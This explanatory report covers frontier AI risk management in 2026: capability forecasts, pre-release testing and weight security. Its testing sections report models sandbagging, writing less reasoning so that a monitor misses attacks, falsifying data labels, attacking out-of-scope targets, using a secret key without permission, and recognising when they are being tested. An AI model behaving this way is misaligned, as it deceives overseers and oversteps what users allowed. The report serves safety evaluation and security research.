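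In its 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

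Forecasts can also overestimate progress on real work. Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, between June and October, the length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

Hacking resembles those tidy tasks, since an attack either works or fails and a model can practise it many times. So the underestimates are probably the more relevant warning for cyber thresholds. Naam's finding applies more to thresholds for automated research, where much of the work is messy.

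*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, helps to explain why simple trend lines fail. Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted data not used to fit them. The arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with heavy RL to work through problems in writing, brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. But a single straight line still worked best on one of four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on such conditions. If so, simple trend lines are most likely to fail for the abilities that a developer intends to train.

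### Safety margins

A margin below the dangerous level has to cover growth in effective compute both between tests and while safeguards are being built. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute grows 5.2-fold during nine months of building. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase, a model may fall just short of the trigger in one test and be almost four times past it by the next. The full margin is therefore 4 × 5.2, or about 21-fold. Testing at every doubling would cut it to about 10-fold. Anthropic's old sixfold margin, combined with fourfold steps, could leave only a factor of 1.5 for building safeguards, which ninefold annual growth would use up in little more than two months.

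*AI breakout time* borrows a simpler unit, time, from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A developer can likewise estimate how many months its models are from a threshold, though the estimate depends on the assumed rate of progress.

Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability at a score of 140 on a capability index, and needs nine months to build safeguards. It tests every month and starts building them when a model reaches 128. Epoch AI found that its own index rose by about 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. At 14 points a year, models would take 10.3 months to go from 128 to 140. Because the company tests monthly, it might notice a score of 128 up to a month late, but it would still finish the safeguards with about a week to spare.

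Suppose the company's latest model scores 127, as GPT-4o did. This is just below the trigger, so the work has not started. The company then applies much more RL to a base model with the same loss, and the next model scores 142.5, as o1 did, which is past the dangerous level. A forecast based on loss would have shown no change. Tests during the RL run would have given only as many weeks of warning as were left in the run.

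The company would need a margin of 26 points, or almost two years of progress at the faster rate, to cover both a jump of that size and nine months of ordinary growth. With a smaller margin, it would have to hold the new model back until the safeguards are ready.

### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No participating company would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that more often recognise when someone is testing them.

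Loss has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A fixed compute limit could miss such models, whereas loss falls when pretraining methods improve. Loss also remains useful after models have reached the top scores on older benchmarks.

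Perplexity is hard to compare across companies' models, however, because it is calculated from the average loss per token, and their tokenizers split text differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 nats, while another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200 nats and predict the passage equally well, yet their perplexities are 2.23 and 2.72. Converting the total loss to bits and dividing by the passage's length gives about 0.29 bits per byte for both.

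Training data also differ, and a model that has seen more code will usually predict code better. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) therefore compares its small models by benchmark scores instead of loss. It finds that better data contributed 3.24 times as much as better model design to efficiency gains between 2019 and 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's published curves are comparable.

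These problems look solvable if companies share a test set. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data, so it could report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text from many fields and score every company's base model on it in bits per byte.

Gains made after pretraining are a bigger obstacle. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses such gains, which is one reason to include other measurements. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more RL, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case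 Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

Developers could also manipulate the figure. Kaplan argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. For instance, it might leave some code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage. An inspector would need access to the company's records and unreleased models to catch this.

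So far there is no limit to enforce. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit or date, and Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) finds no number or deadline in Altman and Brockman's later proposal. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the abilities of fully trained models, how well they evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those additions would make a limit harder to get around, but a developer can measure the first two only once it has a model to test.

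## Testing a model during training and before release

Once training has produced a working checkpoint, a developer can start to replace its forecasts with measurements. There are three kinds of test:

- A capability test measures the most a model can do, for example whether it can break into a well-defended network.
- An alignment test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it stays within its instructions when breaking them would help it finish a task.
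- A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitors still work when someone tries to get past them.

A good result in one kind of test is weak evidence about the others. Suppose Heron 2 passes an alignment test by leaving alone an unlocked server outside its assignment. It may still be able to break into a bank's computers, and a criminal might get it to do so by dividing the attack into twenty innocent-looking requests. Heron 2 would be following its user's instructions throughout.

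The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how companies combine capability and safeguard tests. If a capability test shows that a model needs special protections, testers attack each protection separately, which makes a weak one easier to find. They also attack all the protections together, because protections that work separately can still fail in combination.

### One biology test and one cyber test

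When OpenAI released Astra, it published the model's test results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One of the biology tests covers practical laboratory know-how, which a novice trying to make a weapon would probably lack. OpenAI wrote the test's 60 multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published them. Some of the answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure.

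For comparison, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question. These answers scored 80% (48 correct), which OpenAI uses as its threshold. Astra gave 38 correct answers (63%), apparently well below the experts, but it refused or only partly answered many questions because OpenAI trains its models to be careful with this material. OpenAI counted those 16 responses as correct, which raised the score to 54 (90%). The adjusted figure is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong.

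Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, so OpenAI treated it as High. For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a version without the usual refusals, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI retired an older Critical test partly because it leaked information about the answer. The model had to find which protein in a group of five would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some checkpoints inferred this from a setting whose name contained "single_true".

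The browser attack that helped put Astra at the Critical level came from a test in which OpenAI's experts gave the model the browser's source code and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra had web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not suggest ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

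This test had no human comparison group and had little need for one, because OpenAI's Critical level concerns what a model can do without human help. However, the test covered only one browser, while the Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI also relied on the operating-system attack and its automated tests.

The security company Irregular tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts did. These results do not contradict each other, because the targets and working conditions differed. However, a company with only Irregular's result could have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

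### Why poor elicitation makes a model look safer

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that breaks into a network has shown it has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given too little time, the wrong tools or a badly worded request. Capability tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, and weak elicitation makes that bound too low. A thief with a copy of the weights could spend months trying to get more out of the model.

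The software around a model can greatly affect its test scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with an adapter made for OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard software. For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher figure is the relevant one, because an attacker can choose whatever software works best. Critics quoted in the article think the higher score overstates Astra's general intelligence, and they may be right.

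Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include plans to elicit a model's full abilities. Outside testers also need suitable access. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without guardrails and could read the model's raw reasoning.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

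Astra was following instructions in that experiment, but there is some evidence of models underperforming for other reasons. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 would sandbag to keep testers from removing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects something similar in the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI's own biology tests found little improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain this.

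### How much a clean test result can show

If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, that could still mean as many as 1,000 failures a day.

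| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 20,000 | about 0.015% | up to 150 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | up to 1 |

One of the outside tests of Astra shows why the number of runs matters. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983<sup>100</sup>). A hundred runs had been enough to detect the behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them.

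Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Astra falsified nothing, but by the same formula, the true rate under those conditions could still be as high as 0.015%.

Even a low measured rate can mean many incidents. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, or in 0.063% of tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. At a rate of 0.063%, a million such tasks a day would produce about 630 flags daily. Customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff, so the rate outside the company could be higher or lower.

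The formula is also valid only if the test runs resemble real use. If Heron 2 misbehaves only when a file contains a certain kind of instruction, 3,000 clean runs without such files provide no evidence about that failure. Clean runs also provide little evidence if Heron 2 can detect that it is being tested and behaves better during tests.

### What outside testers found on Astra

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo tested a nearly final version of Astra in six simulated environments and counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. This happened in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo could not compare Astra with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could not read that model's reasoning.

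Apollo said that, given this awareness and the short time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI published these findings in its system card.

Astra may have recognised more tests than it mentioned. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that take people 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and roughly estimated Astra's figure at 15 to 40 minutes. Recognising a test is probably much easier than solving such a problem, so 41.1% is probably a minimum.

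UK AISI also tested whether Astra stays within the limits of an assignment. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by using fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In separate tests, UK AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting.

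UK AISI published its own post about the hacking evaluation on 28 September. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's most similar test had the opposite result. OpenAI used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and planted a second copy of each answer on a server outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that server in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Greater skill may explain part of UK AISI's result, because a better hacker will complete more of the attacks it begins. Even so, the two tests suggest that Astra's good behaviour depends a lot on the situation, and neither test should be used alone to measure its alignment.

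Evaluation awareness also makes bad results harder to interpret. Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. Its attacks are less alarming if it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated. But UK AISI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their assignments.

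OpenAI's own staff tested how Astra's reasoning changes when it is told that a monitor is reading it. They instructed Astra to attack the planted server. When they didn't mention a monitor, one that could see only the written reasoning caught every successful attack. When they told Astra about this monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some of the attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings came with no written reasoning. A second monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

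Popular accounts have reported these findings imprecisely. Rodriguez (2026) said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo's conclusion was narrower and covered only what its own results showed about alignment. UK AISI made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall, because it had not directly tested whether Astra evades monitors.

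OpenAI went ahead with the release, arguing mainly that Astra respected restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol across its alignment tests. At the launch, Pachocki said that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Six days later, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

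OpenAI also said it would not let models become harder to monitor beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that their alignment carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit. Live Science reports that safety concerns then led the company to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. The next version it released, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi.

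The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports strong evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet seen.

### Replies and partial remedies

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. OpenAI's best evidence for this comes from its simulation of staff coding tasks. OpenAI took records of real tasks, cut each conversation off partway through, and let Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue with simulated tools. Astra mentioned being in a test in only 9.6% of these tasks, and received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra received 57% fewer.

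This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor in ordinary coding work. It is weaker evidence about unusual, higher-stakes situations, and it doesn't rule out that Astra sometimes recognised the simulation without mentioning it. Anthropic has used a similar filter, choosing its main case studies from transcripts where the model never says it is in an evaluation, but considers this far from enough.

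Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use, and correctly classified current safety tests as tests. A developer could use such a probe to identify its least realistic tests, or to find runs in which a model may have recognised a test without saying so. But the result comes from a single, older model, and a model whose internal activity differs between tests and real use does not necessarily behave differently.

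More realistic tests would also help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety work, and measured how well the models could distinguish the simulation from real deployment. Simulations built from real records, like OpenAI's, are more realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Connecting a test to real systems would be more realistic still, but a failure could harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

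A more direct approach would be to run the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and compare the model's behaviour. If the behaviour stayed the same over thousands of runs, the model's awareness of being tested would matter much less. UK AISI is running follow-up experiments on whether Astra's belief that an environment is simulated affects what it does there. But such experiments can only cover the clues researchers think of, and a more capable model may notice others.

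### Tests before internal deployment and before release

Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison set out when or how often a developer will test its models. Before internal deployment, alignment tests matter most, because employees may give the model access to code, credentials and experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents. The models then went through a period of restricted use before wider access. The company can also test capabilities at this stage, but it may have to repeat the tests if training continues.

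Before release, testers can examine a nearly finished model together with the protections that customers will encounter. Four private organisations tried to get past Astra's safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked a request. None of them found a serious method, defined as one that unlocked forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated attackers did find new ways to get help with developing attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of that search took about 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, so a smaller search that found nothing would not be very reassuring.

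A safeguard test should also measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests from legitimate users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

Outside testers had very little time with Astra. Apollo had three days and could read the model's reasoning at high speed for only two of them. That was long enough to run one task 30,000 times, so the number of runs was probably not the main constraint. Testers also need time to read transcripts, follow up on odd behaviour and design situations the model does not recognise. UK AISI said limited time had reduced the depth of its work, and it could not complete its tests of how easily people can monitor Astra during long tasks. UK AISI's post on the simulated attacks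 came out 25 days after the release.

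## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer can hold back a model that does badly in tests, but only while nobody else has a copy. Heron 2's weights are stored on the company's servers throughout the months of training and testing.

### The argument for security before training

The argument for finishing security before training starts has four premises: a thief who copies the weights has full use of the model, the thief can remove its safeguards, nobody can undo the theft, and strong security takes longer to build than a model takes to train. There are reasonable objections to all four.

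According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), weights are an attractive target because they are the product of vast amounts of compute, data and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

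That price excludes startup costs. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and people who know how to run it. This would stop many amateurs, but a government could easily afford a few dozen chips. A chip shortage would hinder a thief who wanted to run thousands of copies to automate research more than one who wanted help with a single attack.

Some safeguards, such as filters, monitors and account bans, operate on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the model. Refusals are part of the model, but Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security* that a thief can remove them. Thiergart co-leads a task force that aims to make the highest security level defined by RAND available to American AI companies.

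A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a stolen model would lack the dangerous ability rather than just refuse to use it. This might work for some specialised biology. It is less promising for hacking, because a model that can find and fix software flaws has most of the knowledge it needs to exploit them. A thief could also train the stolen model on the missing material.

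Leaked weights have already proved impossible to recall. By mid-2024, RAND had counted one clear case and one arguable one in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, and cited leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A stolen model loses its advantage as others catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American developers are usually a few months apart and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Diario TI. If anyone can download a model as good as Heron 2 nine months after it is finished, even perfect security will have protected its advantage for only nine months. RAND accepts that guarding copies of a model is pointless if its weights are public.

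Nine months can still be valuable if defenders use them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of companies so they could repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. A thief with the weights could have started attacking as soon as the repairs began.

Thiergart also replies that an intruder who can reach a model can sabotage it as well as steal it. She expects the incentive for sabotage to grow when two countries are level and AI does much of the research, since even a short interruption might then put one of them permanently behind. This is a good reason to protect training systems, but it does not show that secrecy remains valuable once rivals have caught up. The objection is therefore a serious argument against very expensive protection for a company with a short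 lead.

RAND warned that some of the strongest protections, such as redesigning data centers, could take years, whereas pretraining takes weeks or months. Many other improvements are much faster. When it announced the 2024 study, RAND (2024) listed seven priorities, including fewer copies of the weights and fewer people with access, and said companies could achieve all of them within a year. None was in wide use at the time. A company that has to move up several security levels should start the slow construction and hardware work before it finishes the basics.

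### RAND's five security levels

The current vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 study, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security specialists from government. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories, ranging from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. Strong defenses in one category do not make up for weak ones in another, since even good encryption is little help if an engineer with the key takes a bribe.

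RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and the experts judged how feasible each attack would be for each class. For instance, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than 80%. Eight of the attacks were probably feasible only for the top two classes, so a company used to dealing with ordinary criminals could easily overlook them.

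Each security level (SL) describes the protection needed against one class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; an outside security review |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies; an insider programme; two independent layers of security |
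| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; weights encrypted in use; four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

A security layer counts as independent only if it would still hold if all the others failed. If an attacker had a 10% chance of breaking each independent layer, the chance of breaking two would be 1 in 100, and the chance of breaking four would be 1 in 10,000. But these odds would not apply if a single stolen administrator account could open several layers at once. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

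The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and public data cannot settle the matter because most attacks by well-resourced states stay secret. RAND intended the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard for certifying companies.

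### A data center designed for SL5

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. It did not think anyone could use ready-made products and standard methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for an SL5 facility for inference, which means running a trained model, that developers could build with proven technology.

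The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts. Some of the links between them are data diodes, which physically allow data to pass in only one direction. An attacker who sends something in through a diode cannot get anything out through it. For the most sensitive components, engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that each one behaves as specified. They also leave out every feature the facility doesn't need, because each extra feature is another thing to attack.

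This security requires restricting the facility's outside connections, keeping its software fixed and letting few people enter. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit the facility's general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facility is still a design, and RAND's next step is detailed engineering and a prototype.

The design protects only trained models, which is a larger limitation for a developer preparing a new generation. During training, researchers constantly change their code and move huge amounts of data between chips, which is hard to combine with fixed software. Heron 2's finished weights could be kept in a building with this design while its checkpoints remained in a much less secure one.

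In 2025, Thiergart asked what a radically simpler set of training software would look like, and thought the industry needed an answer within one or two years. She also expected SL5 to require cooperation between companies and government. In an essay published by IFP, members of RAND's team similarly proposed a national sprint toward SL5.

### The main defences

A thief can steal whichever copy of the weights is least protected. At SL2, researchers can still copy the weights to other servers, possibly without the security team's knowledge, but every copy must have the same protections. The company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the company keeps a few central copies, for example one each for training, research and customers. No employee can create another without approval from several people, including a senior executive.

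RAND's SL3 also allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights, 50 to work freely with them on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them with a limit on the output. Some of the experts wanted to reduce access to the low tens of people, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

Restricted software can ease this conflict. A researcher can run or fine-tune a model through a program that accepts data and returns results but never reveals the weights. The program needs careful design, because someone can copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that reads out one weight. Safety researchers would be among those hindered, since popular tools for studying a model's internal workings give full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rules.

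Requiring two people to approve access protects against a single corrupt employee or stolen password. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes an arrangement in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees who need access ask a coworker for it, give a reason, and receive it for a limited time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends a similar rule as part of a baseline for the industry.

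An attacker who controls two employees' laptops could approve their own request. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that guards the weights, so that other staff have time to notice. The delay won't help if colleagues approve requests without reading them.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a chip must decrypt the weights to use them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside a sealed part of the hardware. The sealed part creates the decryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and that code outputs only the model's answers. A hacker or administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data.

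RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next important step, but as of 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks and were not ready for large-scale use. Anthropic has published design principles for a confidential computing system, which can protect customers' messages as well as the model. The main remaining weakness is the approved code, since a mistake in it could still leak the weights.

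Insider programmes deal with people who have legitimate access. RAND suggests screening these employees thoroughly every six months and giving colleagues an easy way to report concerns. It cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking information, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

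She doubts that AI companies can simply adopt the government's security clearances, because the process is too slow and many of their technical staff are foreign citizens who would be hard to replace. AI agents with an employee's access are a new kind of insider and also need limits on what they can do.

### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier models are so large that a slow connection is a defence. Suppose Heron 2 has a trillion weights and stores each one in 16 bits, for a total of 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. A thief could copy the whole model in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit a second, which would give the security team time to notice.

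However, a thief does not need an exact copy. A model often still works reasonably well with each weight reduced to 4 bits, which would shrink Heron 2 to half a terabyte.

| Outgoing speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 5 years |

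The lowest speed roughly corresponds to RAND's example for SL4, which limits the data leaving in a year to 5% of the weights' size. For Heron 2 that is 100 gigabytes. RAND recommends a large margin because even part of a model might be useful to a thief. At this level, hardware has to enforce the limit, for instance through cables with a low maximum speed, because a hacker might switch off a limit set in software.

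A limit of 25 kilobits a second on outgoing data would also apply to customers' answers, which leave by the same route. At about four bytes per token, this is roughly 800 tokens a second, enough for 16 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A service with millions of users could not operate under that limit.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how much data can leave a system. Some thought companies could adopt them easily, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive. How practical a limit is depends largely on the system. A training cluster at a single site has little reason to send large amounts of data outside, so a tight limit is practical there. Servers that answer customers need a higher limit, combined with checks for unusual volumes and for output that isn't readable text.

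### What developers claim and what outsiders can confirm

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some were much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by capable states. Both estimates come from outsiders and neither is the result of an audit.

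Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels, whose numbers do not correspond exactly to RAND's. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing its third level before any model needed it, because it expected that upcoming models might. It first applied the level to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic has since adopted some measures from higher levels of RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions limits on outgoing data and a rule that only approved programs may run. The rule is an SL4 measure, but the limits fell short of SL4 because Anthropic enforced them in its network rather than in hardware.

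OpenAI ties its security to the High and Critical levels of its own framework. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found less public detail about OpenAI's measures, but that finding predates OpenAI's tighter protection of the weights for Astra. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 to SL4 depending on the capability. These levels are targets, and recommending them does not show that the company has reached them.

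Most of what outsiders can confirm comes from accidents and break-ins. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several, including a reported 2023 hack of OpenAI's internal messages and Anthropic's accidental exposure of the source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, in March 2026. The following month, a small group reportedly used Mythos without permission through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic told CBS News that it had found no breach of its own systems. Unauthorised users like these can use the model only until the company shuts them out, because they do not have a copy of its weights.

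None of these incidents shows how well either company protects its weights. Neither company is known to have had its weights stolen. This is some evidence that ordinary criminals haven't taken them, since criminals might sell or publish what they stole, but spies would keep a theft secret. Companies also have a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. A common standard would at least let independent auditors check the same things at each company. NIST, the US standards agency, has made a start with its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which identifies threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

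### Anthropic's security work in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing controls were not designed for. The company then put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary.

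Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also left pretraining and RL for a time to work on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

The company reduced the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had specifically allowed it, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It also extended monitoring of its machines and retired old infrastructure.

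In November, Amodei gave further figures in an essay that also announced a delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. According to Diario TI, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and built highly restricted computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal. It was also replacing outside software with its own.

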